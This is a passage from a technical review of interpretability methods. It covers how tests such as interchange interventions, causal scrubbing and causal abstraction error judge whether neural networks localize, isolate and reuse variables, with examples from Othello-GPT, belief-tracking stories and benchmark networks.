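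To check this, the researchers chose one pattern of discs for each playable square that makes a move there legal, and deleted the neurons that detect it. For squares outside the central 16, the probability the network assigned to the move fell by more than 90% on 34% of the boards with that pattern, compared with 8% of the boards where a different pattern made the same move legal.

This is direct evidence of separate mechanisms, but each handles particular moves and patterns. An ordinary Othello program would apply the same check for trapped discs to every square and direction. Othello-GPT has many detectors for particular places, much as the handcrafted equality network has two copies of one comparison, so there is little reuse of the rule a person would write down. The detectors are only part of the explanation, since most moves kept more than a tenth of their probability after the deletion.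 Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following such local rules.

The network may not rely only on its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so a successful edit doesn't show that the network relies on that representation alone.

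### One board for several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested reuse by training transformers of the same size on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear and the rule for legal moves also differs.

Board directions fitted to ordinary Othello could edit the board in either variant almost as well as directions fitted to that variant. This worked in the game with disappearing discs even though the two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Another experiment paired Othello with a copy of the game in which the names of the squares were scrambled. At every layer except the last, a single rotation turned activations from one version into activations that worked for the other.

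This is reuse of variables, which doesn't imply reuse of the mechanism that updates them. Ordinary Othello and the two-disc variant need different updates, and the same opening moves can produce different boards, so a network trained on both has to infer which rules apply.

Chawla and colleagues traced much of this decision to a short path through the feed-forward block in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the feed-forward block in layer 5. The layer 4 block's output is strongest for squares where the two games differ. To test the path, they used openings legal in both games and looked at next moves legal in only one. Ordinary Othello's share of the probability on those moves was 0.48. Steering the path raised that share to 0.68 in one direction and lowered it to 0.01 in the other. Steering a different head in layer 5 had no such effect.

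Deleting the path lowered the total probability on legal moves only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The path is a good candidate for a separate mechanism because removing its components caused this specific fault. Tests that used only boards on which the games agree would have been unlikely to reveal it.

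The arrangement also depends on how different the games are. When the second game was the one with disappearing discs, openings that fit both games were extremely rare after the first few moves. On these openings, layer 5 represented the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the alternative board with only 67%. Steering layer 2 towards the alternative game raised accuracy on its board to 77%, so the network seems to settle on one game in its early layers and then mainly track that game's board.

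### Who believes what in a story

The Othello researchers began with probes, but Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed an algorithm and tested its variables with swaps. In one of their simple stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, unless the story says that Bob could see what Carla was doing.

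Only three of the 15 models tested were more than 80% accurate both with and without sentences about who could see whom. The main experiments used one of them, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 92% and 95%.

In the proposed algorithm, the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second of their kind. At the word "coffee", the model stores the numbers for Carla and the cup with the drink's number. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model takes their numbers to the end of the prompt, looks back for the drink number stored with them, and retrieves "second drink". It then looks back again to find which word is the second drink.

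Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. It requires two copies of the same information. The model stores one copy, the address, beside other information that it may use later, and puts the second copy, the pointer, in the place where it will use that other information. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves what is stored beside the address.

One swap gives especially clear evidence. In the source story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the state at the end of this prompt into the original run, where the first drink was "beer" and the right answer was "coffee". The model should answer "tea" if the copied state holds that word, but if the state holds "first drink", it should answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

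The model answered "beer" when the researchers swapped a layer between 34 and 52, and "tea" when they swapped a layer after 56. The model therefore seems to find the position of the drink first and the word itself several layers later. The main swaps were:

| What the researchers swapped | Where in the text | Layers | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for characters and objects | Their names | 20–34 | The other drink in the original story |
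| Stored numbers for character, object and drink | The drinks | 33–38 | The other drink in the original story |
| Number of the right drink | End of the prompt | 34–52 | The drink with that number in the original story |
| The drink itself | End of the prompt | After 56 | The source's drink |

The first swap worked only when the researchers held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer both changed and still matched, so the answer stayed the same.

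A similar dependence appeared when the story said whether Bob could see Carla. The source and original stories differed on this point, and a successful swap changed "unknown" to the right drink. Swapping the sentence about what Bob could see worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping the question and answer worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither swap worked alone, but doing both together did. We would expect this if the model were matching an address in the sentence with a pointer in the question. Someone who tested only one swap at a time might have concluded that the variable had disappeared in these layers.

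The variables in these stories are localized, but their locations change as the model works, and some exist in two copies. It is less certain that the variables are isolated, because the swaps in the table exchanged the order of the characters and objects together. They therefore don't show that one could change a character's number without changing the object's.

The evidence for reuse is also weaker than it first appears. The model uses lookbacks for three jobs, but in different layers. It matches the information about who can see whom between layers 24 and 31, finds the number of the drink around layer 34, and retrieves the drink between layers 52 and 56. Each layer has its own weights, so the model repeats a similar routine in several places instead of using one routine for all three jobs. The swaps don't identify the weights that carry out each lookback.

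### When two characters become twenty items

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also report finding the mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and on BigToM, an existing collection of stories about belief. But the stories they wrote had only two characters, so every item was either the first or the last of its kind.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, looked at longer lists, using plain facts instead of beliefs. Suppose the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. After a swap at the end of the prompt, the answer reveals what the copied state contained:

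- "Jam" means that it contained a position, because Ann comes second in the source and Joe, who loves jam, comes second in the original.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann.
- "Pie" means that it contained a direct pointer to the word "pie".

In a list of 20 items, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the other two signals had more influence. The researchers found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. An algorithm that combined all three signals predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

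These results help explain why, in the previous section's Gemma experiment, swapping positions mostly failed in the middle of a list even though the model still answered correctly. They also suggest that an algorithm based only on order would be a poor account of how a model tracks beliefs in a story with many characters. Prakash and colleagues' algorithm passed its tests, but those tests covered the easiest case for it.

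### Predicting the shape of the activations in advance

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, first worked out from the training data what a modular representation should look like, then measured whether the network had one.

Their data came from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the researchers merged the five symbols into one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only those tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one combined five symbols.

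To predict the next token well, a network has to track what earlier tokens imply about the current state of each process. In a simpler case with two hidden switches, it could track the probabilities of all four combinations of on and off, which takes three numbers because the four must sum to 1. Or it could track the probability that each switch is on, which takes two numbers. If the switches are independent, those two numbers are enough to calculate all four probabilities. For example, if one switch is on with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5, both are on with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The third number is needed only if the switches are correlated.

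For $N$ processes, or "factors", in which process $n$ has a state space of dimension $d_n$, the joint and factored representations need

$$D_{\text{joint}} = \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n\Big) - 1, \qquad D_{\text{factored}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

dimensions. Each of the five processes had dimension 3, so a joint representation would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and a factored one would need $5 \times 2 = 10$. Shai and colleagues proved that the factored version loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, which means that once the tokens are known, the state of one process reveals nothing about the others.

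The joint hypothesis predicted that 135 dimensions would account for 95% of the variance in the activations, and the factored hypothesis predicted 10. The actual number was about 100 at the start of training and settled at 11.

The model in the main experiments had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint representation, so its result alone couldn't establish a preference. But models with 480 dimensions, more than enough to hold it, gave similar results.

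The factored hypothesis also predicts that the five processes will occupy perpendicular subspaces. To check this, the researchers varied the symbols of one process at a time, keeping the other four fixed, and recorded which directions changed. If the subspaces are perpendicular, the separate dimension counts should add up to the count for all the directions together. After training, the separate counts added up to 14 and the combined count was 12, so the subspaces were nearly perpendicular. Overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the two main directions of each process, the number the theory predicts.

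The theory fixed the number of dimensions at 10 before anyone examined the network, and the method for counting them used no information about the five processes. The researchers used such information to find each subspace, but they couldn't choose how many dimensions it had. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can't provide this kind of evidence, because a good score partly reflects the search for a rotation.

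### When the hidden processes are not independent

Some dependence is compatible with a factored representation. The researchers arranged the five processes in a chain, so each one's behaviour depended on the symbols of those before it. The processes were still conditionally independent, and the network again represented them separately.

They then broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. A token's five symbols are all informative if it is genuine and all uninformative if it is random. The network can't distinguish the two kinds with certainty, so its best estimates for the five processes become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses information.

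Networks trained on this data still went through a factored stage. At every noise level, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the factored prediction, even though this made the network less accurate. With more noise, they later spread into additional dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs also showed this bias, but less clearly in larger networks.

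This bias makes modular variables more plausible in networks trained on natural data, but also harder to interpret. A network may represent two things separately because they are independent, or because tracking them separately is a convenient approximation early in training. Finding perpendicular subspaces does not show which explanation is right.

The experiments also leave open whether the subspaces amount to a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it. In this data, the correct beliefs about a process correspond one-to-one to the probabilities of its next symbol. Adding up the network's output probabilities gives those probabilities, at least when the processes are independent. The beliefs may therefore be as easy to read from the output as from the activations, and if so, they would not meet the requirement that a world model be "emergent". The measurements also didn't change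 any activations, so they don't show that later layers use the subspaces separately.

One piece of evidence concerns the weights. After training, the network's first layer, a table that turns each token into a vector, used about 12 dimensions. Representing the symbols separately takes 12, with two dimensions for each of three processes and three for each of the other two. The network had therefore learned to split tokens into their hidden parts in its first layer.

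Later layers must combine those parts with earlier ones to update the five beliefs, but the geometry doesn't show whether they use separate weights for each belief. A researcher could test this by deleting small groups of weights and checking whether the network gets worse at predicting one process while its predictions for the other four stay the same.

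## How the tests perform when the true structure is known

In most experiments so far, researchers had to interpret a score without knowing how the network worked. They can judge a test better on a system whose structure they know, such as a network trained to follow an algorithm, a network compiled from a program, or a simpler simulated system like a logic circuit. A useful test should score the right explanation of the system well and a wrong one badly. A test of modularity should also distinguish a network with separate parts from one that mixes them. Researchers have often compared right and wrong explanations, but they have rarely compared modular and entangled networks that follow the same algorithm.

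### Training a network to pass

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training. Unlike distributed alignment search (DAS), which leaves the network unchanged, this method fixes the site in advance and changes the network until swaps there work:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm and assigns a set of neurons to each variable.
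2. The researcher swaps one variable's neurons and works out what the algorithm outputs under the matching swap.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. Weights before the swapped site get two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run.
4. The process repeats with other inputs and variables, and the researcher can combine it with ordinary training on the task.

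For a variable $V$ and a network with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$\sum_{b,\,s}\text{Loss}\big(A_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\ N^{\theta}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

If it reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm with $V$ as its only intermediate variable is an exact abstraction of the network.

The paper's smallest example is a network for "$x_1$ and $x_2$", in which each of two hidden units should store one input:

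$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2.$$

The network outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1, which is right for all four inputs. But 6 of the 32 possible swaps fail. For instance, copying $h_1$ from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs False although both variables are now true. A single training step raises 0.45 to 0.5012 and 0.5 to 0.5512 and slightly changes the output weights and the threshold, after which all 32 swaps succeed.

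The two crossed weights are still 0.05 after training, so each unit still responds to both inputs. Training strengthened the main connections until the crossed ones no longer affected any answer. A network trained to pass the test can therefore score perfectly even when its units each respond to both inputs.

A larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. Some digits never appeared in certain positions during training (there was never a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, for example), and the test images included these missing cases. The network was a standard image classifier, and the scores, including interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), were:

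| Training method | Accuracy on test images | IIA on training images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus images with rearranged digits | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within each position | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

Training with swaps within each position gave the highest IIA on the training images but almost total failure on the test images. So a network can pass nearly perfectly on familiar inputs without being able to recognize a digit in a new position. Swaps between positions, such as copying the top-left digit's activations into the top-right site, come closer to testing reuse because they require the network to use the same code for a digit wherever it appears.

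But the improvement probably came from the swaps in effect giving the network the missing cases, rather than from a new internal organization. The swaps took place early in the network, where convolution applies the same weights across the image, so copying activations there is almost the same as moving the digit in the picture. Adding rearranged images worked nearly as well. The ordinary network's 88.8% is also partly due to the architecture because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, convolution keeps information from different parts of an image separate.

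They also trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Extra training sentences made it almost perfectly accurate but left its IIA very low, whereas swap training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. IIA can therefore distinguish two networks that are about equally accurate. But the low score shows only that the first network didn't store the variable at the site the researchers had chosen, and it might have stored it elsewhere.

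### Parts that the algorithm leaves out

Interchange intervention training puts no restriction on neurons that belong to no variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes $3x+2$ using three nodes, only one of which is supposed to do the work. Suppose, for example, that the nodes and output are

$$p = 3x+2, \qquad q = x, \qquad r = x, \qquad y = p + q - r.$$

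Every swap of $p$ succeeds, because $q$ and $r$ cancel. But the nodes outside the intended circuit still affect the output. If we run the network on $x = 1$ and copy $q$ from a run on $x = 4$, the output rises from 5 to 8.

The strict version of the training method also swaps parts outside the circuit and penalises the network if its answer changes. For such a part $U$ and the correct answer $y_b$ to the base input, the additional loss is

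$$\sum_{b,\,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N^{\theta}_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

Gupta and colleagues used this method to build 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most of the circuits came from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The transformers Tracr produces follow their programs by construction, but most of their weights are zero, so they are poor substitutes for trained networks. The new transformers follow the same programs, with weights much more like those of ordinarily trained networks.

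Without the penalty, networks with a perfect IIA still had parts outside the circuit that changed the output when swapped. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a site can control the output as the algorithm requires, but not that the rest of the network is irrelevant. In the 17 main models, which were trained with the penalty, no part outside the circuit changed the output in more than 9% of swaps, and most never changed it.

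Strict swaps would also expose the AND network with a record, which answers from its record when both sites disagree with it. A researcher would not need to swap the two sites together, because copying in a record with both values changed makes the network use the wrong values.

Calling these circuits known is somewhat circular, because the researchers used swaps both to train the networks and to confirm the result. Other interventions fit the circuits less well. When the researchers set single parts to zero in one model, the median part outside the circuit changed the answer 75% of the time. This is weak evidence against the circuit, since zeroing can push a network into unnatural states, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true. The penalty also covered only one outside part at a time. Replacing all the outside parts at once with their average activations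 greatly reduced accuracy on some tasks, especially those with numerical answers, where even small deviations count as errors.

The benchmark was still useful for comparing methods that search for circuits. ACDC tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal changes the output, while Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. ACDC scored higher in about 74% of comparisons between the two. A gradient-based method called edge attribution patching did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

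An earlier comparison found no clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, but it relied largely on circuits found by hand, which may be incomplete. In GPT-2, some parts outside the published circuit for the naming task have larger effects than some inside it. A circuit can also contain parts it doesn't need, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes a formal test for this.

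InterpBench does not yet test DAS. Its circuits consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks rather than directions. Each network also performs only one task, so it has too few features for superposition.

### Resampling everything that should not matter

Strict swaps change one outside part at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that, in a single run, changes everything that is irrelevant under a hypothesis.

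In the paper's example, a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), this hypothesis permits several replacements:

- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 there too.
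- When the network computes A, the second and third numbers can come from any input.
- C's activation can come from any input.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, making every permitted replacement with randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. A score of 100% means performance is unchanged, and 0% means it is no better than if the correct answers were shuffled.

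An ordinary swap mostly tests whether the output changes when it should, while scrubbing tests whether it stays the same when it should and how the network computes each variable. For example, replacing the second and third numbers while the network computes A would expose a network whose A depends on them in a way that affects the output, which an ordinary swap of A doesn't check. Scrubbing still doesn't reveal which weights perform each check, since a network could check both numbers with the same weights and pass.

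Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Detailed accounts of two branches of its computation preserved 88% and 84% of its performance when tested separately, but only 72% when tested together, where a single run could mix activations from up to 51 inputs. For induction heads, which help a language model continue text it has seen earlier in the prompt, a simple account preserved only 35% of performance, while a more complicated one preserved 86%.

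A wrong hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always agree in the data, scrubbing cannot determine which one a part of the network detects. Scrubbing can also make a network look better than it is. If two noisy terms tend to err in the same direction, drawing them from different inputs makes their errors cancel more often.

One of the developers, Buck Shlegeris, later wrote that the main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research. He doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up well.

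### Right and wrong explanations of simulated systems

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 30 measures on ten systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502 processor. The only neural network is a transformer that Tracr compiled to rank numbers. For each system, the researchers wrote a correct high-level explanation and made incorrect versions of it.

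Some measures compared only outputs, some compared sensitivity to inputs, and others compared the information in internal states. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated correct explanations from incorrect ones. The best was the paper's own causal abstraction error (CAE), which averages the mismatch between system and explanation over random interventions on one or more variables. Unlike IIA, CAE can set variables to any value and compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also assigns random values to parts the explanation leaves out.

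The researchers then built six cases in which a wrong explanation is hard or impossible to detect without intervening:

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without the check on left-out parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a part that scales the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It omits a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Caught | Caught |
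| It credits the output to a variable with no effect | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Its rule is wrong only for values that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It treats a variable that affects the output as having no effect | Missed | Caught | Caught |

IIA detected only two of the six, partly because of how the benchmark applied it. In the case with the wrong value, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $m + 3$, while the explanation uses $m = 3x$ and then $\tfrac23 m + 3$. These are the same variable on different scales. Swaps copy activations without translating them into numbers, so they can't distinguish the two, but questions about modularity don't require that distinction.

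In the table's last case, the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and then $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, but the explanation computes $y = 3x + 2$ directly from $x$. Copying $m$ from a run on $x = 2$ into a run on $x = 1$ gives $y = 8$, while the explanation predicts $y = 5$. This ordinary swap exposes the mistake, so the benchmark must have left it out, perhaps because $m$ affects nothing in the wrong explanation. IIA's success on values that no input produces is also odd, because swaps normally copy only values that inputs produce.

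IIA's failure on the two cases with omitted parts is better evidence of a real weakness, because ordinary swaps never touch those parts. The backup path computes

$$y = m \ \text{or}\ (a \ \text{xor}\ b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are equal in ordinary runs, so the path is silent. If both are always 0, InterpBench's strict swaps would miss it too, because copying a 0 over a 0 changes nothing. Random values reveal the path, but they also count a connection against the explanation even if no input ever activates it. As with dormant pathways, whether that is right depends on whether the explanation is supposed to cover unusual internal states.

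The check on omitted parts has been tested little outside the six constructed cases, because only two of the ten systems had any such parts. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that CAE can't rule out a contrived alignment map. All their wrong explanations describe the wrong algorithm or the wrong conditions for it. They did not compare a system that has separate machinery for each variable with one that gets the same results from shared machinery.

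### How many swaps a claim needs

A network can get a perfect score on a small sample even if some swaps would fail. If a fraction $p$ of swaps would fail, the chance that $n$ random swaps all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires roughly $3/p$ swaps, or about 30 if one swap in ten fails and 300 if one in a hundred does. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern on compiled transformers of increasing size, where the number of interventions needed to find an error depended on how rare the error was and not on the complexity of the network.

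Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. To know this average to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, the formula requires 738 swaps for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of 1 point. It applies only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. Researchers often check the score as they go and stop when it seems convincing, and each check increases the chance that they stop on a misleading score.

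Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, a range that the researcher updates after every swap and that has a 95% chance of containing the true average at every step. In one version, a candidate value stays in the range until a gambler betting against it would have multiplied the initial stake by 20. When results vary little, this version needs far fewer swaps than a simpler confidence sequence. In one test, Asiaee cut a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and compared the smaller network with the original. The betting version needed 64 swaps to certify at least 90% agreement, and the simpler one needed 1,141.

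The score for the same pair of networks depended on how many units were swapped. The networks agreed 99% of the time when each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Researchers who report IIA should therefore state how they chose the swaps, including how many parts they changed together.

Searching for failures makes the sample unrepresentative. To correct for this, Asiaee gives each result the weight

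$$w = \frac{\text{chance of this swap under the original rule}}{\text{chance of this swap under the search}}.$$

The weighted average still estimates the original quantity. In five runs per method, however, searching didn't reduce the number of swaps needed. The better search method needed a median of 118 swaps to show that agreement was below 70%, compared with 88 for random sampling. It needed 3,800 to certify agreement above 90%, compared with 1,217 for random sampling.

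Searching among many explanations also raises the chance that a wrong one passes. If each of 20 wrong explanations independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. DAS searches a continuous range of rotations, so there is no obvious number to divide by. The practical solution is to score the final rotation on swaps that were not used in the search.

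More statistical precision doesn't settle where a computation takes place. For the naming task in GPT-2, Asiaee certified that restoring the activations of either a 3-head circuit or a 13-head circuit recovered at least 95% of the original behaviour. Both claims are statistically sound, but they don't determine which heads belong in the explanation.

### Finding variables without a hypothesis

All these tests need someone to propose an explanation first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) studies how to learn the high-level variables from low-level measurements alone. It assumes that the measured variables influence each other through a smaller number of hidden factors.

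Suppose neurons 1 to 3 each influence neurons 7 to 9, and neurons 4 to 6 each influence neurons 10 to 12. A diagram of this needs 18 arrows. With one factor for each group, it needs only 12, six into the factors and six out of them. In general, let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if variable $i$ directly influences variable $j$. The low-rank assumption is that

$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m}\big(Q_{ik}\wedge R_{jk}\big),$$

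where $Q_{ik}$ is 1 if variable $i$ feeds factor $k$, $R_{jk}$ is 1 if factor $k$ feeds variable $j$, and there are fewer factors than variables. So one variable influences another exactly when some factor connects them.

Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction of the original system. They add an "anchor" assumption to guarantee that the method finds the true factors, up to relabelling and similar changes. Each factor must have at least one variable that feeds only that factor and at least one that receives input only from it. Other neurons can take part in several factors, so the method allows some polysemantic neurons.

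This is a promising way to generate hypotheses, but it assumes much of the structure that a test of modularity is supposed to detect. The conjunction network that needed a 20° rotation has no anchors among its hidden neurons, because both neurons contribute to both variables. Low rank alone isn't informative either, because every neuron in a fully connected layer influences every neuron in the next, so a single factor can account for the whole diagram. The method can find useful factors in such a network only if many of those connections are effectively absent.

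### What would fool each test

For each of the main tests, the table lists the sense of modularity it is relevant to and a system that would pass without having that property. It includes two tests from earlier sections that do more than swap a single site.

| Test | Sense of modularity | A system that would fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping one variable, using neurons or a rotation | Localization | A site that stores two words and passes as a site for "the first word entails the second" |
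| Swapping one variable, using a flexible map | Localization | An untrained network, if the map can compute the answers |
| Joint swaps | Isolation | The network with a record, if its output is A XOR B |
| Strict swaps of single parts outside the circuit | Localization | The AND network with a record, if it keeps two copies and ignores them when they disagree |
| Causal scrubbing | Localization, and which inputs each variable depends on | A network that detects topic and passes as detecting sentiment, because the two always agree in the data |
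| Causal abstraction error | Localization and isolation | The two-gate circuit, if the researcher describes it in terms of L and R |
| Confidence sequences for IIA | None beyond the underlying swaps | Any network that fools those swaps |
| Low-rank discovery | Localization | A fully connected layer, which fits a single factor whatever it computes |
| Deleting the weights one variable needs | Separate mechanisms | One shared computation with a separate output connection for each variable |
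| Swapping values between positions or tasks | Reuse | Two separate mechanisms that write their results in the same code |
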